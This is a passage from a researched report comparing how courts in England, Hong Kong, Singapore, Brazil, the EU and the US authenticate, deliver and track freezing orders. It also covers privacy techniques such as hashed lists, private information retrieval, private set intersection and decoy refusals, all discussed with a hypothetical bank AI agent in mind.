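These statements are more convincing about the wallet holder than about everyone else. When ordinary delivery is impractical, a court can approve another way of serving a party, known as substituted service. It can accept a token for this purpose even though it cannot be sure that the holder will read it. Suppose a trader sells a watch for USDT and never looks up the buyer's wallet. The token was visible, but the trader did not see it and had no suspicion to follow up. Under the English rule that constructive notice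 is not enough, the trader would not be in contempt.

An exchange could be in a different position. If a compliance officer opens the link and reads the injunction, the exchange has actual notice. If its software flags the token and staff choose not to open the link because they want the fee, they are probably wilfully blind. If the software never looks for such tokens, the exchange may simply be unaware of the injunction. The Hong Kong courts could take a stricter view, but both orders dealt with how to reach the wallet holders and did not settle the liability of third parties who later dealt with those holders.

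Chu also predicted that exchanges would hesitate to deal with the wallets because of their duties under anti-money-laundering law. This seems likely, and may matter more than contempt. Many exchanges already screen wallet addresses, and a visible court notice could persuade a screening company to label a wallet as risky. An AI agent that used the company's data could then avoid the wallet without having to find the token. Somebody would still have to find it and check that it was genuine.

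Labelling a wallet can also affect the wrong people. Yip and colleagues describe *Wang Weiqing v Zhuo Yihao* (2025), in which a Hong Kong court set aside a proprietary injunction over an exchange's hot wallet, an online wallet it used for its operations. The claimant had not properly told the judge about defences the exchange might have because of the nature of the wallet. An exchange may hold many customers' money together in a hot wallet, so a notice there could cast suspicion on all those customers. If the court later discharged the injunction, nobody could erase the record of the transfer. The claimant could update the linked page, but software that had copied only the warning would not receive the update.

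### What each record could catch

| Record | What a searcher needs | Who makes the entry | What it shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form AA restriction in England and Wales | The property | HM Land Registry, at the request of the applicant or on a court order | The court, date, case reference and who can consent | The Registry will not register a dealing without consent or a court order |
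| Register of Inhibitions | The debtor's name | Registers of Scotland, from the creditor's documents | The creditor, the debtor and the date, with more in the full document | A court can set aside a later sale or mortgage |
| Proposed list of reporting restrictions | The case name or number | An administrator, from a form that court staff send | The case and end date, with the terms for subscribers | Evidence of what a publisher knew |
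| Hong Kong token | The wallet address | The claimant's side, with the court's permission | A link to court documents | Service on the wallet holder, with an uncertain effect on others |

A title number or wallet address identifies a single property or wallet, so software searching by one would not confuse two people called Alexander. But a general freezing injunction also covers money in the bank, and bank accounts have no public register where an applicant could record the order. The agent at the third firm could check every wallet and property connected with the £400,000 payment and still miss the £5 million order. It would find the order on the land register only if it looked up a house unconnected with the payment.

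A register that people search by name, like Scotland's, could cover bank money as well as land. It would need better identifying details than a name and address if software searched it millions of times a day. Unlike Scotland's, it could not publish entries before service.

The Law Commission's two tiers would suit such a register once the respondent had been served. The public tier could show the respondent's name and whether the order was still in force, while registered banks and payment firms could also see the sum, the exceptions and any written consents. The tiers would not help before service, because revealing that a freezing injunction exists is enough to tip off the respondent. A section 4(2) order can usually appear on a public list at once, since only its terms are likely to prejudice the jury.

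## Authenticated orders and closed feeds to banks, registrars and issuers

A court or public authority can use a closed feed to notify banks of a freezing injunction without alerting the respondent, because the feed sends authenticated orders or requests only to approved recipients. Brazil, the European Union and the United States have such systems, though the American one is for criminal investigators and does not freeze assets.

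Proving that an order is genuine, delivering it and showing that it is still in force are separate jobs, and few systems do all three. In the £5 million case, the third firm has a delivery problem on Wednesday because nobody has sent it the order. If a stranger emails a copy to the firm's AI agent on Thursday, the agent has to work out whether the copy is forged. If the same copy arrives six months later, the order may be genuine but no longer in force.

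### Proving that an order is genuine

In March 2026 Singapore's courts warned the public about fake court orders that told victims to pay money into a bank account to avoid legal action. Their warning, *Scam Involving Fake "SG Courts" Court Orders and Fund Transfers* (2026), lists signs of a forgery, such as another public body's logo, a threat of arrest or a payment demand sent through a messaging app. These signs would catch a careless forger, but anyone with an AI model can now write convincing legal language, and a forger could copy the court's seal from a genuine English order.

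The fraudsters in Singapore wanted their victims to send money, but a fake freezing injunction could do damage by stopping payments. Someone could email one to a competitor's bank just before payday. A fake discharge of the £5 million order could be even worse for the applicant. If the agent accepted it as genuine, it might release money that nobody could get back.

Anyone who receives a recent civil order from Singapore can usually check it online for free. Singapore Courts' *Authentic Court Orders* (2021) describes the system, which started on 2 January 2020. Each order in the system carries a QR code and a nine-character access code. Someone with a paper copy scans the QR code or types in the access code, then enters the case number and completes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. The website then provides the court's own copy to compare with the paper one.

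PDF copies also carry a digital signature. The court's software creates it by calculating a hash of the file, like those OFAC publishes for its sanctions lists, and signing that hash with a key that only the court has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes £5 million to £500,000, the file's hash changes and the check fails.

The website proves that an order is genuine, but it does not deliver orders or reveal any that the user has not already heard of. Someone guessing would need both the case number and the matching access code, and there are about 100 trillion possible codes if each character can be any letter or digit.

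The CAPTCHA blocks legitimate software as well as abusive software. An AI agent at a bank could still check the signature on a PDF, which does not require visiting the website, and pass paper copies to an employee. If the agent solved the CAPTCHA, it would be doing what the courts put it there to prevent. It would be better to give registered firms a separate connection for their software and limit how many orders each firm could check per hour.

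A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one. The system does not cover orders from before 2020 or some types of later order, so a document without a code may still be valid. An agent that receives one should treat it as unconfirmed and ask the court to confirm it, using contact details from another source.

The website also confirms only what an order contained on the day the court issued it. If the court discharged an order in March, a bank that checked it in June would get the same result as in January.

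### Showing that an order is still in force

A court could solve this problem by giving each signed order a status entry that it can later change. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has published a suitable method called the Bitstring Status List. W3C designed it for digital credentials, such as a driving licence on a phone, that the issuer may have to withdraw. For court orders, it could work as follows:

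1. The court signs a machine-readable order that includes the web address of a list and a position in that list, such as 94,567.
2. The list is a long string of zeros and ones. A 0 means that the court has not withdrawn the order in that position, and a 1 means that it has.
3. If a judge discharges the order, the court changes the digit at position 94,567 to 1, then signs and republishes the list.
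4. Before making a payment, the bank's software downloads the list, checks the court's signature and reads the digit.

The standard requires room for at least 131,072 entries, and the bank downloads them all, so the court cannot tell which order the bank is checking. At one bit per entry, the list is only 16 kilobytes before compression. It contains no names, and an unused position looks the same as a live order because both are 0. The court could therefore publish the list even while an order was secret. An outsider could count the orders that had ended but could not tell whom they concerned.

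W3C also allows longer entries. With two bits, a court could mark an order as in force (00), varied (01), suspended (10) or discharged (11). A bank that found 01 would know its copy was out of date and could ask for the new terms.

Somebody would still have to update the entry when an order is discharged or relaxed. A court clerk could do this after a discharge, but the parties' lawyers can relax an English freezing injunction by written agreement without telling the court. The applicant would have to promise to report such agreements, or banks would rely on wrong entries. A list that a bank downloaded in the morning could also be out of date by the afternoon.

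None of this would help the third firm on Wednesday, because without a copy of the order it would not know which position to look up.

### From a Brazilian judge to the debtor's banks

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, runs a system called Sisbajud that carries freezing orders from judges to banks. The rules are in its *Portaria No 3, de 14 de outubro de 2024* (2024), amended in August 2025. Courts must use Sisbajud for orders to any institution authorised by the central bank. A judge can send an order another way if the system is down, does not support the order or would be too slow, but must give reasons.

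1. A judge or authorised member of staff logs in, usually with a digital certificate or a personal password, and enters the debtor's tax number and the sum to freeze. The judge can name a bank or leave that field blank.
2. If the field is blank, Sisbajud consults a central bank register that shows which institutions each person or company deals with.
3. It makes the order available only to the institutions where the debtor is a current customer. If several belong to the same financial group, one of them receives the order for the group.
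4. Each institution searches its records by tax number. An individual's number has 11 digits. For a company, the first eight digits of its number cover all its branches.
5. The institution freezes what it finds, up to the stated sum. Until it reaches that sum or sends its reply, it must keep looking and allow no debits of any kind.
6. It replies with a code that describes the result. Sisbajud rejects the whole file if its structure is wrong, and rejects individual records if their contents are invalid.
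7. The judge then orders the institution to release the money or transfer it to a court account.

Under article 854 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can order banks to freeze a debtor's funds without telling the debtor first. Banks with no connection to the debtor never receive the order, which helps to keep it secret and protects the debtor's reputation. English judges, unlike their Brazilian counterparts, have no register of where people bank, so the applicant's solicitors have to find the respondent's accounts themselves or guess.

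Using tax numbers also avoids most of the false matches that a name search would produce. A Brazilian bank has a simpler task than an English one because it only has to hold a sum of money, not decide whether a payment is in the ordinary course of business. If the law protects some of the money from creditors, the debtor can raise this with the judge after the freeze. Postponing that question makes the freeze easier to automate, but it could leave a family temporarily without money for rent.

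Sisbajud still misses some assets. If the debtor only operates an account on someone else's behalf, the bank replies that the debtor is not a customer, so money in a cousin's name is not frozen unless the judge also enters the cousin's tax number. Sisbajud also covers only banks where the debtor is already a customer when the judge files the order, so it would miss an account the debtor opened at a new bank the next day.

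An institution that misses the deadline for answering a request must explain itself to the court the next day, and a local holiday doesn't excuse the delay. The CNJ must publish the percentage of requests that each institution failed to answer properly, updated monthly. These figures put pressure on slow banks, but they only measure whether a bank replied on time and in the right format. A bank that promptly reported "no account" for a customer who had one would not be marked down. The CNJ must also publish monthly statistics on how effective the freezing orders are, which should be more useful to creditors.

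Courts release money through the same system, so a bank can wait for an instruction and does not have to judge whether an old order is still in force. The judge is supposed to order a transfer within five working days of the bank's reply, but the money stays frozen until somebody at the court acts. Every six months the CNJ sends courts a report on money they have frozen and neither released nor transferred, which suggests that courts sometimes forget about it.

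### Land and cryptoassets in Brazil

For land, Brazil has a national database, the Central Nacional de Indisponibilidade de Bens (CNIB), where courts enter orders that stop someone from disposing of property. Registrars and notaries search it by tax number. Because a CNIB entry is recorded against the person, it can cover property that the creditor does not know about, whereas an English Form AA restriction works only if the applicant has found the property.

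A newer system, Constrijud, sends land registries court orders such as seizures and notices of pending lawsuits. According to the legal directory Chambers, courts had to have it running from August 2026. A creditor's lawyer can enter the order, but the registry receives it only after the court has confirmed the details. This guards against false entries but may slow filing, since lawyers could previously start an electronic filing themselves. Registrars are supposed to check for new orders at least every two hours. It is too early to say how well Constrijud works. Courts have up to two years to connect their own systems, and older channels remain open for orders that Constrijud cannot yet transmit.

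Until recently, a Brazilian court looking for cryptoassets had to write to each exchange separately. In August 2025 the CNJ launched CriptoJud, which is modelled on Sisbajud. According to Silva and Soares's *CriptoJud* (2026), the system lets courts send enquiries and freezing orders directly to the Brazilian platforms that have joined.

CriptoJud cannot reach foreign exchanges or self-custodied wallets. Only the owner of a self-custodied wallet holds its private key, the secret code needed to move the assets, so a court may need the owner's help to seize them. A suspect in a criminal case can refuse to help by relying on the right to silence. A debtor can therefore defeat the system by moving cryptoassets to a self-custodied wallet before the order arrives, and the transfer may take only minutes.

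### Confidential lists for American investigators

Sisbajud sends an order only to the debtor's own banks. A US programme under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 sends the same confidential names to thousands of institutions to find out which have dealt with those people. It serves law enforcement, and private claimants cannot use it.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) posts suspects' names, addresses and other identifying details on a secure portal, which it updates every two weeks. An agency must first certify that it has credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering. Each financial institution must then search for accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six months, and report any matches within two weeks. By September 2025, FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests, 7,239 about money laundering and 886 about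 terrorism (FinCEN, 2025).

The regulation behind the programme, 31 CFR 1010.520, forbids an institution from revealing that FinCEN has asked about someone, except as needed to comply with the request. A match gives investigators only a lead. It does not freeze the account, and they need a subpoena or other legal process to obtain the bank's documents.

FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, from December 2025, gives estimates of the programme's size and cost. On average there are 116 requests a year with about five names each, and 12,726 institutions search for every name:

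116 × 5 × 12,726 = about 7.4 million searches a year

FinCEN estimates that the searches cost institutions about $67.5 million a year, which is only about $9 a search but roughly $116,000 a name. If a court circulated a freezing injunction in the same way, most of the cost would come from searches by firms that had never dealt with the respondent.

The estimate assumes four minutes per name. FinCEN raised this to 32 minutes in 2022 after complaints, but later went back to four because most institutions use automated searches and most results are clear. Small institutions may take much longer; one credit union's staff needed a day or two to review a request. Of the eight organisations that commented on the programme in 2025, six asked for more identifying details to reduce false matches.

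The programme shows that thousands of firms can receive confidential names in files that their software can read, but it is far too slow for a freezing injunction. A name that just missed one update would not go out for almost two weeks, and the institutions could take another two weeks to reply. In the £5 million case, the agent got its instruction two days after the order.

### The European Account Preservation Order

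*Regulation (EU) No 655/2014* (2014) lets a creditor ask a court in one EU country to freeze money in a bank account in another. The debtor is not told until the bank has acted, but then promptly receives the order and the creditor's documents and can challenge the freeze. The UK never joined the scheme, so the applicant in the £5 million case could not use it from England.

The court authenticates the order with a stamp, a signature or some other method. It fills in a separate form for each bank, with the debtor's details, the sum and the instruction to freeze it. Another part of the form, which goes only to the creditor and debtor, contains the judge's reasons and a list of all the banks concerned. A bank therefore does not learn from its form what the debtor may have done or where else the debtor has accounts. An English bank served with a freezing injunction, by contrast, can ask for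 the evidence the judge saw.

A creditor who has won a judgment can also ask the court to find the debtor's accounts. A public authority in the other country then gets the information, for example by checking a register or asking all the banks there, and gives it to the court but not to the creditor. The debtor normally has a right to know about the disclosure, but the authorities wait 30 days before telling them so that the freeze can take effect first.

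If a bank cannot identify the debtor's account with certainty from the order, it may be able to get the account number from that authority. If it still cannot identify the account, it must not carry out the order. EU legislators evidently accepted that banks would miss some debtors' accounts in order to avoid freezing the wrong ones.

The creditor faces more obstacles than an English applicant. Before judgment, the creditor must show that the claim is likely to succeed, whereas an English applicant need only show a serious issue to be tried. The creditor must also normally provide security for any damage to the debtor. The court may take up to ten working days to decide, or five if the creditor already has a judgment.

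European creditors do not use the European Account Preservation Order much, according to *Conference report 'European Account Preservation Order'* (Santaló Goris, 2025). At the December 2024 conference, a Luxembourg lawyer said that Luxembourg's own procedure was simpler and had easier requirements. Another found the European procedure's standard forms complicated but valued the search for accounts and the certificate in which the bank reports what it has frozen. German courts often require security for the full amount of the claim, while Spanish courts ask for much less. The European Commission was due to report on the procedure by January 2024 but had not done so by the conference.

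### Lawful orders and stablecoin issuers

Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens even in a self-custodied wallet, by programming the token's smart contract to block transactions from a particular address. An issuer could therefore stop a transfer of its token that CriptoJud could not. Nobody can do this for bitcoin, because it has no issuer.

The US GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. It allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if it is able to comply with any "lawful order" and does so. Under the definition in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, the text of the Act, a lawful order must:

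- be final and valid, and come from a court or authorised federal agency under federal law;
- require the issuer to seize, freeze or burn its stablecoins, or prevent their transfer (burning a token removes it permanently from circulation);
- specify the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity"; and
- be subject to judicial or administrative review.

Reasonable particularity matters because an issuer usually does not know who owns a wallet. An order that gave the wallet's address would probably meet the requirement, but one covering "all stablecoins belonging to the respondent" probably would not, because the issuer would have to investigate before it knew what to freeze.

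In April 2026 the US Treasury proposed detailed rules in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The proposal treats a wallet address as an "account" and covers transfers between people other than the issuer, which most lawful orders already concern. Its main example of a lawful order is a seizure warrant. Some federal orders also require the issuer to burn tokens and issue the same amount to a government wallet. The method works for law enforcement, as investigators have already used lawful orders to seize stablecoins worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

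Private claimants may benefit less from it. An English freezing injunction is not a lawful order because it is not issued under US federal law, and it normally names a person rather than a wallet. A victim who claims to own stolen stablecoins and can trace them to a particular wallet has a better chance of getting a suitable order from a US federal court than someone with an ordinary damages claim. The word "final" might exclude some interim orders, but seizure warrants also come before any trial.

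Orders under state law do not fit the definition, but issuers must separately be able to block transactions that violate federal or state law. FinCEN and OFAC expect that some state court orders will require issuers to use this ability. The proposal does not require an issuer to decide for itself whether a transaction is illegal. It also lets each issuer choose its own technology and procedures, so it would not create a common channel for delivering court orders.

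FinCEN and OFAC, both part of the Treasury, do not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, finished its own stablecoin rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the Treasury's rule would take effect 12 months after the final version comes out. For most of 2027, issuers will therefore have to comply with lawful orders under the GENIUS Act itself, without the Treasury's rule.

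An AI agent may be able to detect a freeze of this kind, because on Ethereum the smart contracts for USDT and USDC, the two largest dollar stablecoins, let anyone check whether the issuer has blocked an address. The check would not show why the address was blocked, and the reason could be sanctions or a theft rather than an injunction. The respondent can make the same check, so the freeze is no longer secret once the issuer blocks the address.

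### The costs of closed feeds

Most of these systems are better at proving or delivering an order than at showing its current status.

| System | How the recipient knows it is genuine | Who receives it | How the recipient learns of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic Court Orders | A digital signature or the court's own copy | Nobody, unless someone passes on the order | The system does not show changes |
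| Sisbajud | It comes through the courts' own system | Institutions where the debtor is a customer | A release order through the same system |
| CNIB | A court or other authority made the entry | Registrars and notaries who search | A cancellation in the database |
| Constrijud | A court confirmed the entry | The land registry | A further court order |
| CriptoJud | It comes through the courts' own system | Brazilian platforms that have joined | A further court order |
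| Section 314(a) | It comes through FinCEN's portal | About 12,700 institutions | There is no order to change |
| European Account Preservation Order | The court's stamp, signature or other authentication | The bank named in the order | A further notice if a court changes or revokes it |
| GENIUS Act lawful order | No common method | The stablecoin issuer | No common method |

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone at any one institution warns the respondent. If five banks receive the order, the chance of a warning is about 1 in 20,000. If 12,726 institutions receive it, as under section 314(a), the chance is:

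1 − (1 − 0.00001)^12,726 = about 12%

The 1 in 100,000 figure is invented, but the comparison favours sending an order only to the respondent's own banks. To do that, the court needs a register of where everyone banks, which would be valuable to thieves, blackmailers and curious officials. Cryptographic matching might let firms check for a respondent without seeing the other names, though it can also leak information.

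A feed that banks trust also makes a false order more dangerous. Someone with a Brazilian judge's password could freeze a person's accounts at every bank at once, with no forged seal to alert the banks. Sisbajud's rules require institutions to report suspected fraud urgently and allow a designated judge at the CNJ to cancel irregular orders. Limiting what each user can do also helps. Bailiffs, for example, can file freezing orders but cannot release money or see bank statements.

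A genuine order can freeze too much money if several banks apply it separately. Suppose the respondent in the £5 million case has £3 million at each of five English banks, and each bank receives an instruction through a feed to hold up to £5 million. Together the banks would freeze all £15 million, although the injunction would leave the respondent free to spend £10 million.

Sisbajud has this problem because each institution applies the limit separately, unless it belongs to a group that can share the limit out. The system warns the judge if the debtor has registered a single account for court freezes. Article 854 also requires the judge to cancel any excess within 24 hours of the banks' replies. The EU instead requires the creditor to request the release of any excess, and presumes a creditor who fails to do so is liable for the damage. A central service could divide the £5 million between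 the banks from the start, but it would need the balance at each one.

Small firms may find a feed too expensive to join, but leaving them out gives respondents somewhere to move their money. The European order covers only banks that take deposits and make loans, so a payments company that does neither would never receive one. If the third firm in the £5 million case were such a company, an English feed with the same limit would not have helped its agent on Wednesday. Including every small firm would close that gap, but without a register of customers to direct the orders, more people could leak them.

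National feeds are also of limited use when the respondent has money abroad. Only Brazilian judges and court staff can use Sisbajud, so an English applicant would first need a Brazilian court to act on the English order. The GENIUS Act requires foreign stablecoin issuers to be able to comply with lawful American orders, but this requirement does not cover English ones. The European order takes effect in other participating countries without any special procedure, but only because those countries have agreed on a common form and accept one another's court decisions. An agent at a payment firm with customers in 20 countries might need 20 separate connections, and would still receive nothing from a country whose courts deliver freezing orders by hand.

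## Confidential queries and what they still reveal

A closed feed sends an order to firms that a court or applicant has chosen, whereas in a query system a firm checks a confidential register before it acts. The agent at the third firm, for example, would send the respondent's details to the register and wait for an answer before moving the £400,000 on Wednesday. Firms that nobody had thought to notify could learn of the order this way, but the answer might also warn the respondent.

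1. To be useful, the system must make a firm act differently when an order exists.
2. The respondent can search the system, or watch a firm or AI agent that has searched it.
3. Someone who sees the difference can infer that there is probably an order.
4. An open query system can therefore tip off the respondent before the applicant has secured the assets.

Step 1 is hard to deny, since a system that never changed what firms did would not protect anyone's money. But the answer does not have to arrive immediately, or go to the firm that holds the customer's details. The court could receive the answer and then serve the order on the firm.

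Step 2 depends on who may search. If anyone could, the respondent could regularly search for its own name. Limiting access to banks would prevent this, but the respondent could still test its own bank by sending a payment. A £1 payment would be a poor test, because the injunction allows ordinary spending and a careful agent would let it through. A request to move £400,000 would reveal more. Even if the bank doesn't refuse it, an employee may have to review a match, and the respondent might notice that a payment which normally takes seconds has taken ten minutes.

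Step 3 is a matter of degree. Banks stop payments for many reasons, such as suspected fraud, and a respondent would probably assume one of those unless they expected a lawsuit, for example because the applicant's solicitors had just sent them a threatening letter.

The harm also depends on timing. If the third firm refuses the payment on Wednesday afternoon, the respondent learns of the order a few hours early, but the two banks already have it. The main danger is then that the respondent empties an account the applicant does not know about. A leak on Monday evening, before either bank had the order, could have cost the applicant most of the money.

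Cryptography can hide a firm's search from the court and most of the register from the firm. A bank should not have to give a court the names of 10 million customers to find a few respondents, and it should not learn about respondents who are not its customers.

### Hashed lists and partial hashes

Suppose a Brazilian court hashed every respondent's tax number and published the results. A bank could hash its customers' numbers the same way and look for matches, without the court learning whom it had checked. The list might seem safe to publish because nobody can run a good hash function backwards.

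It would not be, because there are too few tax numbers. The last two of an individual's 11 digits are check digits calculated from the first nine, which leaves at most one billion possibilities. An attacker can hash them all and compare the results with the list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, researchers at Specops got about 27.7 billion hashes a second from one consumer graphics card, using the common SHA-256 method. At that speed, the calculation takes:

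1,000,000,000 ÷ 27,700,000,000 = about 0.04 seconds

In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues reversed hashed phone numbers. They could check all 118 billion possible mobile numbers in under 150 seconds. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warn companies not to call hashed data anonymous, noting that a computer can reverse a hashed Social Security number in seconds.

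A deliberately slow hash function such as bcrypt would help only a little. The card in the Specops test calculated about 305,000 bcrypt hashes a second, so a billion would take about 55 minutes. The respondent also knows its own tax number and needs to hash only that one. The court could mix a secret key into every hash, but then banks could not calculate the hashes either and would have to ask the court about each customer.

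With a partial-hash lookup, the bank does ask, but it reveals only part of the customer's hash:

1. The bank hashes the customer's tax number and sends the court the first four characters, such as 3fa9.
2. The court returns the full hash of every respondent whose hash begins with 3fa9.
3. The bank compares these with the customer's full hash.

Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 65,536 possible four-character beginnings, and about 15,000 tax numbers share each one. The court learns only that the customer's number is one of those 15,000. Kim (2026) says in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* that services that check for leaked passwords work in a similar way, and warns that even part of a hash helps an attacker guess the password.

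A court could also guess whom a firm was checking, because it knows who the respondents are. If a firm makes 100 searches a week, the chance that any of them coincidentally begins with the same four characters as a particular respondent's hash is only about 1 in 650. A match the day after the judge made the order would therefore suggest that the firm was checking that respondent. The bank could also identify a stranger whose assets are frozen. If the court returns a hash that does not match the customer, the bank can hash all one billion tax numbers to find the one that does.

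### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. It commonly uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a register has four entries, 7, 3, 9 and 4, and a bank wants the second.

1. The bank writes 0, 1, 0, 0, with the 1 in the position it wants, and encrypts each digit separately. The encryption is random, so even the three zeros look different from one another.
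2. The court's server multiplies each entry by the encrypted digit in the same position and adds up the results.
3. The total is an encrypted version of (7 × 0) + (3 × 1) + (9 × 0) + (4 × 0) = 3.
4. The bank decrypts it and reads 3.

The server has to use every entry for every search, because skipping an entry would reveal that the bank did not want it. This makes the method slow, though it is getting faster. Kim's system answered 2,013 queries a second on a one-gigabyte database with a single 16-core processor, compared with 83 for the fastest earlier system of its type. Kim also tested the system on the hashes of 2.07 billion leaked passwords, grouped into 131,072 buckets so that a user could fetch the right bucket and look for the password there.

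Large companies already use the technique. Apple uses it to find contacts and check for unsafe websites, according to *VIPIR* (2026). *A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2025) also mentions Microsoft's Password Monitor and a system from the browser company Brave.

At Kim's speed, a bank could check 10 million customers in about 83 minutes. But each search needs about 300 kilobytes of traffic, or three terabytes in all, while downloading the whole database would take only one gigabyte. A register of 10,000 freezing injunctions at 10 kilobytes each would be smaller still, at 100 megabytes. Private retrieval is therefore more useful for occasional searches than for bulk checks, and it is useful only if the court doesn't want to give every bank the full list.

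Kim's system does not protect the database from the people who search it. A bank could fetch every entry in turn, and the court would not know which entries the bank had read. The court also could not notice if a company owned by the respondent kept looking up its owner.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) traces research on the problem back to the 1980s. One classic method uses commutative encryption, in which two parties can encrypt a number in either order and get the same result.

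In a toy version, the bank's customers are numbered 2 and 5, and the court's respondents are numbered 5 and 17. To encrypt a number, each side raises it to a secret power (7 for the bank, 3 for the court), divides the result by 47 and keeps the remainder.

| | Customer 2 | Customer 5 | Respondent 5 | Respondent 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted by its owner | 34 | 11 | 31 | 25 |
| Encrypted by the other side as well | 12 | 15 | 15 | 27 |

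The bank sends 34 and 11 to the court, which encrypts them again and returns 12 and 15 in the same order. The court also sends 31 and 25, which the bank encrypts again to get 15 and 27. Because 15 appears in both results, the bank knows that customer 5 is a respondent. It does not learn that the other respondent is number 17, and the court learns only how many customers the bank entered.

Real systems hash the identifiers first. They also use numbers hundreds of digits long, because with numbers this small anyone could find the secret power by trying every possible one. The attack on hashed tax numbers then fails, because a bank would need the court's secret power to encrypt a guess as the court does.

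But the bank can ask the court to encrypt the guess for it. If someone at the bank adds 17 to the customer list, the court will unknowingly return 27, which matches. The calculation includes no check that 17 belongs to a customer. Hagen and colleagues conclude that private set intersection cannot stop someone from testing one number after another. Li, Ranbaduge and Ng (2024), in *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, warn that repeated runs can recover an organisation's entire dataset. With 10 million numbers in each run, 100 runs would cover every possible Brazilian tax number.

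Li and colleagues also describe a version in which only the owner of the secret list learns about a match. Their example is a government financial intelligence unit that wants to know where its suspects bank. If the unit gave banks the names, a bank might accidentally tip off a customer, or close the account before anyone had proved anything. A court could use the same method to find a respondent's accounts.

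1. The court writes a formula that equals zero only for its respondents: f(x) = (x − 3)(x − 8) = x² − 11x + 24.
2. It encrypts the numbers 1, −11 and 24 and sends them to the bank.
3. For each customer *d*, the bank picks a random number *r* and calculates r × f(d) + d, without decrypting anything.
4. The court decrypts the results. Customer 3 gives r × 0 + 3 = 3, which is on the court's list. Customer 5, with r = 7, gives 7 × (−6) + 5 = −37, which means nothing.

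The bank learns how long the court's list is but not who is on it or whether any customer matched. The court can then serve the order only on banks where the respondent has an account. Sisbajud targets orders in the same way using a central register of where people bank, which England would not have to build if it used confidential queries.

However, an official could add an ex-husband's number and find out where he banks, so someone independent would have to approve each name. Verslype and colleagues worked with a government body that links citizens' records for research, and a board that includes scientists, lawyers and privacy specialists must approve each request. In their new protocol, only the body that collects the results learns anything, and it must not collude with the organisations that supply the data. A court office could play the same role, with a judge approving the names.

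The four tools protect different people. In this table, the asker is the bank, and an outsider is someone without permission to search.

| Tool | What the court learns | What the asker learns | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of hashes | At most, who downloaded it | Everyone on the list, by guessing numbers | The same as the asker |
| Partial-hash lookup | The group that includes the customer | Every respondent in that group, by guessing numbers | At most, that a search took place |
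| Private information retrieval | That the bank searched | Whatever entries it fetches | At most, that a search took place |
| Private set intersection, result to the bank | How many numbers the bank entered | Which of them match, and the length of the list | At most, that a search took place |
| Private set intersection, result to the court | Which respondents are customers, and how many numbers the bank entered | The length of the list | At most, that a search took place |

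### Private screening of names and payments

These methods work best with exact identifiers, which English orders often lack. *Privacy-preserving Fuzzy Name Matching for Sharing Financial Intelligence* (Kasyap, Atmaca and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to compare similar names under encryption. The method splits each name into overlapping groups of three characters and turns these into a numerical signature, so Alexander and Aleksander get similar signatures. One organisation sends an encrypted signature, and the other compares it with its own names without being able to read it. Only the organisation that asked learns whether there may be a match.

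Searching for 1,000 names took about 100 seconds against a list of 10,000 and about 1,000 seconds against 100,000. To save time, the method first finds the group of names most like the query, which makes it miss a few matches. At the speed of the smaller test, a bank would need about 12 days to compare 10 million customers with 10,000 respondents. This would be too slow for a nightly check of every customer but could work for a bank that screened only new customers and large payments. Kasyap and colleagues also assume that both organisations enter honest data, so their method would not stop a bank employee from searching for a friend.

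Some private matching is already routine. According to Li and colleagues, financial intelligence units in the European Union have shared information about suspects for more than a decade through a network called FIU.net, using a matching algorithm called Ma3tch. A presentation listed by NIST, the US standards agency, covers encrypted searches for financial crime in projects with the US Treasury, the UK's data protection regulator and Mastercard.

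Private methods can also trace money. Li and colleagues explain FinTracer, an algorithm they illustrate with fraud against Australia's disability insurance scheme. Each bank gives each of its accounts an encrypted tag, which is 1 if the account received the suspect money directly and 0 if it did not. The banks then pass each account's tag to the accounts it later paid, and add up the tags each account receives. If account A received the money and paid B, which paid C, then C's tag is above zero after two rounds of this. The banks do not learn which accounts the investigators suspect.

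An applicant with a proprietary injunction could use something similar to trace stolen funds, even if the thief used other people's names. A shop that sold the thief a sofa would also get a tag above zero, so a tag could justify further enquiries but not an automatic freeze.

### Decoy refusals

The system could hide real refusals by also refusing some innocent requests at random. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance of an order. The system refuses every request when there is an order and 1% of requests when there isn't. Out of 1,000 people in this position, 200 have an order against them and all 200 get a refusal. Of the other 800, only 8 do. After a refusal, the respondent should therefore put the chance of an order at:

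200 ÷ (200 + 8) = about 96%

To keep that chance down to 50%, the system would have to refuse a quarter of all innocent requests. Even then, a respondent who tried again and was refused a second time should put the chance at 80%. The system could instead give each person the same answer every time, but a quarter of its innocent users would then be unable to make payments.

Approvals also leak information. Because the system always refuses when there is an order, a respondent whose payment goes through knows that the register has no order against them yet, and that they may still have time to move the rest of their money. The only way to make approvals less informative is to let through some payments that should be blocked.

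Decoys do protect against people with little reason to suspect an order. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an order should raise that estimate only to about 1 in 100 after a refusal, though such a person is also unlikely to test the system.

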